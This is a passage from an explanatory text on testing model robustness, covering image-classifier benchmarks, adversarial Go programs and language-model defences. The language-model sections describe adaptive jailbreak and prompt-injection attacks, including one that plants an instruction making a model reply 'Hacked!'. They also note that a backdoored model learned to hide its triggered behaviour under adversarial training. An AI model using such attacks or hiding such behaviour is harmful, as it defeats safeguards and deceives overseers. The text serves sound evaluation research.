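Suppose the reference accuracies are 85%, 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 50%, which add up to 420. A model that scores 70%, 55%, 40%, 25%, 15% and 5%, a total of 210, has a UAR of 50. It is only 15 points below the reference at the weakest setting, but it has almost no robustness left at the strongest, so an evaluator who tried only weak distortions would overestimate its robustness. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained against the L2 attack seemed to resist warping until they made the warping stronger.

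The table gives their results for training against L∞ attacks with increasing limits, and for the best L2 training. The last column averages the UAR for L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, none of which these models were trained on.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ | UAR for L2 | Average UAR for six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
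| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Mild L∞ training helped against every attack. But increasing the limit from 4 to 32 raised the L∞ score by 16 points and lowered the L2 score by almost 32. A developer who tested only with L∞ would choose the model with a limit of 16, although the model with a limit of 4 is better on every other measure in the table. The drop in clean accuracy probably explains only part of the drop in the L2 score, since clean accuracy fell by about a sixth and the L2 score by more than two fifths.

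OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a post about the same research, describes a similar case with L1. Training against L∞ attacks at first made a model more robust to both L∞ and L1 attacks. Further training reduced its robustness to L1, while its robustness to L∞ stayed about the same.

Training on more attacks at once did not help much. Joint training on L∞ and L2 took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best average UAR for the six other attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, a method that combines simple random alterations of the training pictures, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 for one network without using adversarial examples or lowering clean accuracy. L2 training gives a much larger gain but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

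Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on the six attacks that make up the average, because the score would then lose its meaning. Researchers have since added other attacks, including a set of 18 that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed, mentioned in *Position* (2024), a review of this work. *Position* also says that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defence will also work against, so developers can't yet replace these tests with theory.

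### Changing the pictures or changing the attack

Deployment can bring unfamiliar pictures as well as unfamiliar attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested the two separately on 706 image classifiers. In a dataset shift, the attack used in training is applied to pictures from another source, or to pictures with fog, blur or other damage. A threat shift uses a new attack on pictures from the usual source. The new attack may allow larger changes, limit them by a different measure of size, recolour the picture or move parts of it slightly.

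| Dataset and attack used in training | Average fall in robust accuracy, dataset shift | Average fall in robust accuracy, threat shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 27 points | 22 points |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the highest robust accuracy under its training attack fell from 70.8% to 44.5% under dataset shifts and to 35.8% under threat shifts. Another classifier ranked only 70th under the training attack, with 53.8%, but kept 46.2% under threat shifts and ranked third when Li and colleagues averaged the results for both kinds of shift. Choosing a model only by its accuracy under the training attack would therefore have ruled out one of the best models for unfamiliar conditions.

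For most models, however, robustness to familiar attacks does predict robustness under a shift. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞, a straight line fits the results under each kind of shift:

robust accuracy on pictures from other sources ≈ 0.64 × familiar robust accuracy − 6.3

robust accuracy under attacks without a pixel-size limit ≈ 0.37 × familiar robust accuracy + 0.7

Familiar robust accuracy here means accuracy on ordinary test pictures under the attack used in training. Raising it from 50% to 70% is associated with a gain of about 13 points on pictures from other sources, but only about 7 points under attacks of a different kind, from 19% to 27%. A line fits the first relationship almost perfectly but the second much more loosely, so the second is a poor guide to how any single model will perform.

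These lines describe differences between existing models, so a model trained with a new method might not fall on them. For existing methods on ImageNet, the trend implies a ceiling of about 43% robust accuracy under dataset shifts.

### New opponents for a hardened Go program

The attacks on images described so far all came from fixed procedures. The board game Go shows more clearly what happens when an attacker learns from the finished model. Go also favours the defender, because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and robustness need not weaken ordinary play.

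KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. It used what is called the cyclic attack, in which it got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The attack worked because KataGo misjudged how safe such groups are.

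KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, the program played a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the attack. The original adversary stopped winning, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that after more training against hardened versions of KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games.

KataGo used 4,096 visits per move in that result. Visits measure how much it searches, and more visits make it stronger. KataGo already plays better than any person at 64 visits, so a win rate against it means little without the visit count.

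Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can connect distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence. These adversaries could query the defended program's network but had no access to its weights.

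| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move for the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic attack, continued from the earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
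| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic attack, from an early adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic attack, from an early adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack belongs to a new family. The adversary induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. All the other adversaries found variations on the cyclic attack, which people find only subtly different and no harder to defend against. The adversarially trained versions of KataGo had been trained on many cyclic positions but still failed against the next variation. A test with a fixed set of attacks would not have revealed this weakness, since after nine rounds the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series.

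The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, even after its training had levelled off. Still, its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it attacked. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits took 26%.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might in principle make a Go program fully robust. But finding the attacks is difficult, and in the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Faster ways to discover varied attacks would therefore help more than further training against the known ones.

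### Unfamiliar and adaptive attacks on language models

There is evidence that adversarial training can help language models against new attack families. Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail against a growing list of disguises, but kept some attack families out of the whole process. They separated the families by how the attacks work, regardless of wording. They then applied 30 disguises from the reserved families to 100 harmful requests, also kept out of training, and removed anything too close in meaning to material from the training process.

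When the list contained 50 disguises, the guardrail labelled 54% of these test prompts safe. When the list had grown to 200, the guardrail labelled 26% safe. A version whose list grew without feedback from the guardrail labelled 38% safe, and a version whose list stayed at 50 labelled 49% safe. Training on a wider and better-targeted range of attacks therefore seems to have taught the guardrail more than how to recognise individual disguises.

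Two things limit this result. The attack families were new to Qi and colleagues' own training, but the existing guardrail they started from may have been trained on some of them. All the versions started from that guardrail, though, so this can't easily explain the differences between them. The test prompts were also fixed, so 26% is the success rate for an attacker who never learns from a refusal.

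Shah and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on models trained with two methods. One method matches a model's answers on a disguised prompt to its answers on the plain one, and the other does the same with its internal activations. In one set of tests, the attacker planted an instruction in a user's text to make the model begin its reply with "Hacked!". The fixed attacks came from a public benchmark. For the adaptive attacks, a small language model made about 19,200 practice attempts against each finished model, then wrote eight new attacks for each of 108 test cases.

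| Model | No defence: fixed / adaptive | Matching answers: fixed / adaptive | Matching activations: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% / 100% | 1.0% / 80.6% | 0.2% / 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% / 96.3% | 2.5% / 94.4% | 0.7% / 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% / 90.9% | 17.8% / 42.6% | 34.2% / 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% / 100% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 39.3% / 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.9% / 100% | 3.1% / 98.1% | 2.0% / 96.3% |

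The fixed tests made both defences look nearly perfect on Qwen3-8B. Against the adaptive attacker, the defence that matches answers gave almost no protection, and the one that matches activations left more than half of cases open to attack. Neither defence was effective on Gemma.

Part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive figures comes from how successes are counted. The fixed figure is the average success rate of single attempts, while the adaptive figure is the share of cases in which at least one of eight attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 2.5% chance of working, eight attempts would break about 18% of cases (1 − 0.975⁸). The adaptive attacker broke 94.4%, so most of the increase came from better attacks.

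One result suggests that the adaptive attacker could have done better. On GPT-OSS-20B with matching activations, it broke 37.0% of cases in eight tries, while the fixed attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time in one try. Reusing the best of the fixed prompts would probably have beaten the trained attacker. As with gradient masking, an evaluator should suspect that the attack is weak when a method with more information does worse. She should also report the highest success rate from any attack.

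Training to match activations protected better against jailbreaks than training to match answers. An adaptive attacker with up to 40 attempts per request succeeded on every request against the undefended Qwen3-8B, on 30% after training to match answers, and on none after training to match activations. On Gemma, the attacker still succeeded on 33% of requests after training to match activations. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the models' gradients, so even the zero on Qwen3-8B applies only to attackers without that access.

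*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could bypass many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Readers of a developer's system card therefore need to know what kind of attacker produced its figures. A result on an outside organisation's prompt-injection benchmark is adaptive only if the attackers worked against the model being tested. If they collected the prompts earlier, on other models, the result shows how well existing attacks transfer. In either case, the card should state the number of attempts per target.

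Even a determined attacker may miss a failure that depends on a rare trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its hidden trigger more precisely, which concealed the unwanted behaviour instead of removing it.

### Leaving one attack family out

A developer who knows of five attack families can estimate how well her training carries over to a sixth. She trains on four of them and tests on the one she left out. Suppose the families are stories, ciphers, false identities, long conversations and forged system messages, and each succeeds 60% of the time before training. She leaves out ciphers. After training, new attacks from the four other families succeed 4% of the time, and ciphers succeed 35% of the time (all the figures here are invented). The share of the gain that carried over is:

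(60 − 35) / (60 − 4) = 25/56 = 45%

She then repeats the procedure with each of the other families left out in turn, keeping the amount of training the same. She should report all five results. If the success rate of false identities falls to 10% when she leaves them out of training, 89% of the gain carried over, and the average of that figure and the one for ciphers is 67%. But an attacker can choose ciphers, where the training helped least, rather than picking a family at random.

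Attack families rarely start at the same success rate, and some are easier to train against, so it is fairer to compare models on a single family. For ciphers, an evaluator would compare the original model, the model trained without ciphers and a model trained on all five families. She should also give each model harmless requests in cipher, to check that it hasn't just learned to refuse anything unusual.

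The attack family left out of training must work by a different mechanism from the families included. A story makes a harmful request look like fiction, a cipher hides the words that would reveal the harm, and a long conversation splits the request so that no single message looks dangerous. If she trained on stories and left out stage plays, attack success on the plays might fall to 6%, which would mean that 96% of the gain carried over, but this would show only that the chatbot responds to plays much as it does to stories. She should also choose the families before she sees any results. Otherwise she might merge two families because training on one protected against the other, and the results on the remaining families would understate how well her method works.

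The 45% describes the training method more than the model she releases, because it comes from a different model with different training data. She will normally train the released model on all five families, since leaving out a known attack would expose users to it, and that leaves no unseen family to test it with. To apply the 45% to the released model, she has to assume that the next new attack will differ from the five known families about as much as ciphers differ from the other four, but attackers have good reason to look for attacks that differ more.

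To get direct evidence about the released model, she needs to test it with either an adaptive attack or a family of attacks that she kept out of all its training.

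## Measuring robustness of image models trained on web-scale data

A developer has to know what a model's training data contain to keep an attack family out of them. Nobody has looked at all the pictures in a training set of hundreds of millions of images from the web. Researchers designed many of the standard robustness tests for models trained on ImageNet, a known collection of 1.2 million photographs. A high score on those tests is hard to interpret for a model trained on web data, because its training set may include images like those in the tests.

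### ImageNet-C and the rule against training on it

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C to measure how well a model classifies pictures with ordinary damage. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, they applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. These include noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital damage (such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression). There is no attacker, and every classifier gets the same damaged pictures, so the test measures average rather than worst-case performance.

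To allow for differences in difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early neural network:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the classifier's errors at five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's errors at five severities)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, against 100 for AlexNet. But it also made fewer errors on undamaged pictures, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that the damage caused, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Classifiers had become more accurate over the years, but damage to the pictures reduced their accuracy no less than before.

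Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because it would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness, and they ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and on any other image dataset. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each group.

Both permissions later weakened the test. Developers trained models on distortions that had different names from the 15 in the test but looked much like them. They also began to train on scraped collections that already included noisy and blurred pictures. Both practices comply with the rule, but the resulting score no longer measures how well the model handles unfamiliar distortions.

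### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. It improves ImageNet-C scores considerably, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Researchers usually leave the corruptions used in ImageNet-C out of the augmentations.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is too weak. They trained several classifiers, each with one type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Classifiers trained with geometric changes did much better than one trained on unaltered pictures, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The augmentation procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture,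 and a few slightly shifted copies overlaid in this way look like a blur.

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation t by a list of numbers f(t). They pass a sample of pictures through a trained network before and after the transformation and average the change in the network's last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then:

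distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

Here a runs over many alterations that the method can produce, and c over instances of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Similarly, a tiny fraction of relevant pictures in web data may be enough to prepare a model for a test.

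They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between pictures.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strength of these ten so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives error rates, with the improvement over ordinary training in brackets.

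| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% (3.1) | 55.7% (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% (8.8) | 56.6% (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9) | 52.4% (5.3) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% (17.1) | 48.3% (9.4) |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the picture, appear equally good on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C, so these corruptions are probably not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues say the spare corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply would not have revealed the difference between the two methods, because they resemble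 the main 15.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran a version of the leave-one-out test on handwritten digits. They used 31 corruptions, 15 of which became the MNIST-C benchmark. For each of the 31, they trained a small network on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the omitted corruption was 91.7%, compared with 90.4% for a network trained only on clean digits. Training on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%, which would have looked like excellent robustness to a reader who didn't know the network had been trained on the test corruptions.

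The average gain was small, but accuracy on some types of altered digits changed greatly, in both directions. Accuracy on digits shifted horizontally or vertically rose from 56.3% to 87.4%, although the network had not trained on shifted digits. But accuracy fell from 91.5% to 75.4% on digits with an inverted stripe, and from 96.0% to 85.4% on rescaled digits.

Mu and Gilmer also tested three adversarially trained networks, which classified only 79% to 81% of the corrupted digits correctly, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary network. On brightened digits, one of them fell to 10.4%, about the same as guessing. Earlier research had found that adversarial training on these digits can teach a network to treat every pixel as black or white, depending on which side of middle grey it falls. This protects against small changes to pixels but helps little when the whole picture gets brighter.

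Augmentation can nevertheless help with real pictures. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) found that augmentations which help with artificial blur also help with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. It also introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Combining the augmentations DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on these renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same categories stayed at about 8%. But no augmentation helped much with shopfronts in France when the training pictures came from North America. Mintun and colleagues suggest that performance on artificially damaged pictures predicts performance on real ones when the two look alike, which would account for this pattern.

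### Effective robustness

A model can also score better on a shifted test simply because it is a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

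They therefore ask how much better a model does on shifted data than its standard accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. If β gives 62% and the model scores 70% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points.

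To find β, Taori and colleagues converted both accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet models to logits, plotted them and fitted a line. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line is logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b. With w = 1 and b = −0.61, for example, a standard accuracy of 75% has a logit of 1.10, so the line predicts a logit of 0.49, or 62% accuracy. For a standard accuracy of 95%, it predicts 91%. A drop of 13 points is therefore normal for the weaker model, but for the stronger one it would be much larger than the predicted 4 points.

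A change to a model can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test, so effective robustness is not enough by itself. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training. On a test that uses the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

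Their study of 204 models concentrated on natural shifts, meaning unmodified pictures from other sources, and found that most methods for making models robust did not help. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On shifts between datasets, some of the best models exceeded the prediction by one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million pictures fell slightly below it.

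In 2021, CLIP seemed more robust than earlier image models. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the categories. ImageNet models typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test, while CLIP lost about 6. Its advantage was larger on sketches and artistic renditions.

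### Why one standard test is not enough

The calculation assumes that acc₁ measures how well a model classifies the kind of image it was trained on. Accuracy on the ImageNet test doesn't measure this for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this mismatch can make the results badly misleading.

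Suppose one model is trained on ImageNet and another on web pictures, and both classify 50% of a set of sketches correctly. Each scores 75% on a standard test made from its own kind of training data and 60% on a test made from the other's. If we predict accuracy on the sketches from the ImageNet test, the web model looks more robust, because its lower score on that test leads us to expect less of it. If we use the web test instead, the ImageNet model looks more robust. Shi and colleagues found this reversal when they compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures.

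Their correction uses both standard tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the predicted accuracy on shifted data is:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

The new formula describes a plane instead of a line. To fit it, the researchers needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies, so they trained some on parts of each collection and others on mixtures of the collections. They made a standard test for each web collection from pictures held back from training, with labels derived from the captions. The table shows the average effective robustness on four shifted tests for models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million pictures from the web collection LAION, or on both.

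| Training data | Number of models | Using the ImageNet test only | Using both standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.1 points | 0.0 points |
| LAION | 14 | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Both | 56 | +3.3 points | +0.2 points |

A plane has more freedom to fit the data than a line, so some improvement was inevitable. But the correction also worked on models that Shi and colleagues had not used for the fit. For CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

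These web-trained models do classify more sketches correctly than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. The zero means that their two standard scores predict their accuracy on sketches. The correction doesn't show whether they had already seen sketches in training. Shi and colleagues point out that the shifted tests may be more familiar to web-trained models than to ImageNet models. Their method also requires knowing the training data, which rules out most commercial models, and it works only where standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well.

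### Separating exposure from generalization

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its effective robustness had several possible explanations. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and the loss function.

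To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then trained the same kind of network on these pictures in two ways, either with this text, as CLIP does, or with ordinary category labels. The networks trained with text fell roughly on the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so text had not made them more robust. They were weak classifiers by CLIP's standards, with the best getting 31.5% on ImageNet, but effective robustness accounts for differences in ImageNet accuracy.

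Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping web pictures and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on the pictures in YFCC-15M alone, then taught it categories by searching the captions for category names. It did about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Earlier experiments had shown that using a random part of a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out the number of pictures as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the greater diversity of the training pictures, and that text matters mostly because it lets developers use unlabelled pictures.

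Shi and colleagues later attributed the same gain to a mismatch between the training data and the ImageNet test. Both explanations attribute the gain to the pictures. But a "more diverse" collection could help either by teaching a model to recognise objects in styles it has never seen or by including the styles in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed the second possibility when a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures did well on ImageNet-R. Instagram has many pictures of paintings and toys, while ImageNet's instructions to its annotators excluded paintings and drawings.

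The direct way to test whether a model's robustness comes from training pictures that resemble the test pictures is to remove them and retrain. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION pictures most similar to the test pictures, until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remainder did worse on some tests but still well overall. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they sorted pictures by style and trained CLIP on natural photographs only, and much of CLIP's advantage on renditions disappeared.

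The two results seem to conflict because the studies removed different things. The first removed images closely resembling particular test pictures but left many other sketches and paintings in the collection, while the second removed the whole style. In the terms used earlier for jailbreaks, the first removed the paraphrases and the second also removed new items of the same kind. CLIP evidently doesn't need to have seen a near-copy of a test sketch, but it benefits greatly from having seen other sketches. Li and colleagues, who built LAION-C, cite both studies as evidence that style-based tests overlap with LAION.

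The presence of a corruption somewhere in the training data doesn't guarantee a good score on it, however. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared how much of their ImageNet accuracy various models kept on shifted data. One of the largest CLIP models kept 94% on average under natural shifts, which the paper defines to include sketches, but only 68% under artificial ones such as noise, blur and imposed textures. No model they tested kept 90% under artificial shifts. The web has many blurred pictures, so CLIP should have done better if a few examples were always enough. Part of the reason may be that the artificial tests include pictures that people find very hard. Web pictures may also be less severely damaged than the test pictures. A claim that exposure explains a score therefore still needs evidence.

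### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built *LAION-C* to replace ImageNet-C for models trained on web data. They had searched LAION and found pictures resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so they designed artificial distortions instead.

The test uses 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 pictures in each. Li and colleagues applied six distortions at five strengths to every picture, which produced about 131,000 test items. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and had 2 seconds after each one to choose a category. The practice pictures had different distortions, so people could not get used to the test distortions in advance.

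| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace each tile | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured line segments replace the detail | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | Strips of the picture and its colours shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
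| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Patches from other pictures cover it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model differs from row to row. A very large model from the EVA family has the highest overall score, 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% on a sample of the test, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how the best models of 2026 would perform.

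A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on distorted pictures. Li and colleagues find the change reassuring, since the models had probably never seen these distortions. However, the models' advantage comes mostly from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the picture. At the greatest strength, shapes or stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and some models probably identify it from the remaining background. A model that answers "boat" because water is visible has not recognised the boat, and would fail on a boat in a car park. The models and the people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures.

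Familiarity may have helped here too. Some of these models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may have prepared them for covered objects. If so, the familiarity came from the training method rather than the training pictures. But the evidence is mixed. One large model from the BEiT family, which also trains on hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers, better than most, but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

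#### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. One is the search for similar pictures. Another is that models that do well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C do much worse on LAION-C, though this could also mean that LAION-C's distortions destroy more information.

The remaining evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two collections of pictures by the average and spread of the features that a neural network computes from them. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim, but FID compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues found that comparing averages predicts errors poorly when a model can learn from a few close examples. A thousand glitched album covers among hundreds of millions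 of pictures would hardly change the FID, yet they might prepare a model for the glitched distortion. The distance from each kind of test picture to the most similar training pictures would be more informative.

The two benchmarks still largely agree on which models are better. For 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. ImageNet-C scores are therefore still useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence that a model copes with unfamiliar damage.

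#### How long LAION-C can stay new

To check that the distorted pictures still held enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues trained one web-trained model further on some 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of starting figures for shapes and stickers.) Accuracy on undistorted pictures hardly changed. The best person scored 55.3% on vertical lines, close to the model's accuracy before this modest extra training and far below its accuracy afterward.

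This shows that the test is solvable, and also that a developer could easily make it worthless. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for ImageNet-C. But the pictures and code are public, and the request doesn't apply to distortions that merely look similar. A developer who has never heard of LAION-C could have good reasons to add an augmentation that covers pictures with random patches, which would make the stickers familiar to the model.

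The artificial distortions will probably enter web collections more slowly than blur did, because few people post pictures made of bent vertical lines. Nobody can say when they will stop being new, and the date will differ between distortions and between models. An evaluator who uses LAION-C today should check the training data of the particular model rather than rely on Li and colleagues' 2025 search of LAION.

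### Checking a claim about a web-trained model

The developer should first describe everything the model trained on. This includes the pretraining dataset (with its date and any filtering), the images used for later training, and all augmentations. The description should also cover any part of the training method that alters images, such as masking patches.

The developer should next search this material for pictures related to those in the test. Matching exact files finds only copies. Searching captions for words such as "sketch" or "blurry" is easy but misses pictures whose captions don't mention the style. Searching by image features finds more, but she should look at the nearest results for each kind of test picture herself, because similarity measured from a network's features can be odd. Mintun and colleagues' measure, for example, placed one new type of noise far from ImageNet-C, although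 it was conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. She should also apply the augmentations to a few pictures and compare the results with the test in the same way.

If a researcher finds training pictures of the same kind as the test pictures, such as sketches, the best evidence comes from training again without them. She should remove every picture of that kind, since studies of CLIP suggest that removing only the closest matches leaves much of the benefit of similar pictures in place. She also needs a control model trained on the same collection with an equal number of pictures removed at random. Suppose an ImageNet-trained model classifies 35% of sketches correctly, the control 69%, and the model trained without sketches 50% (these figures are invented). The web collection then adds 34 points, and 15 of them, or 44%, remain without any sketches. She can reasonably call those 15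 points generalization to a new style. She should also check that the two web-trained models are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, because otherwise some of the 19-point difference between them may have nothing to do with sketches.

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model for this purpose. A smaller model trained on a sample of the same collection can give a rough estimate, although the share that remains may change with scale. If even that is too expensive, or the training data are secret, the claim should be limited to measured accuracy, such as "The model classifies 69% of these sketches correctly." That is true whatever the model trained on, and may be all that a user who wants to sort sketches needs to know. Claiming that the model is robust to styles it has not seen requires evidence that those styles were absent from its training data.

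Someone outside the company can still test the model with a distortion they invent, provided it doesn't resemble any in the published tests or common augmentations and people can recognise the distorted objects. A poor result would show a real weakness whatever the model trained on, but a good result would be ambiguous because the model may have seen similar distortions in training.

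## Testing language-model safeguards after benchmark prompts have leaked

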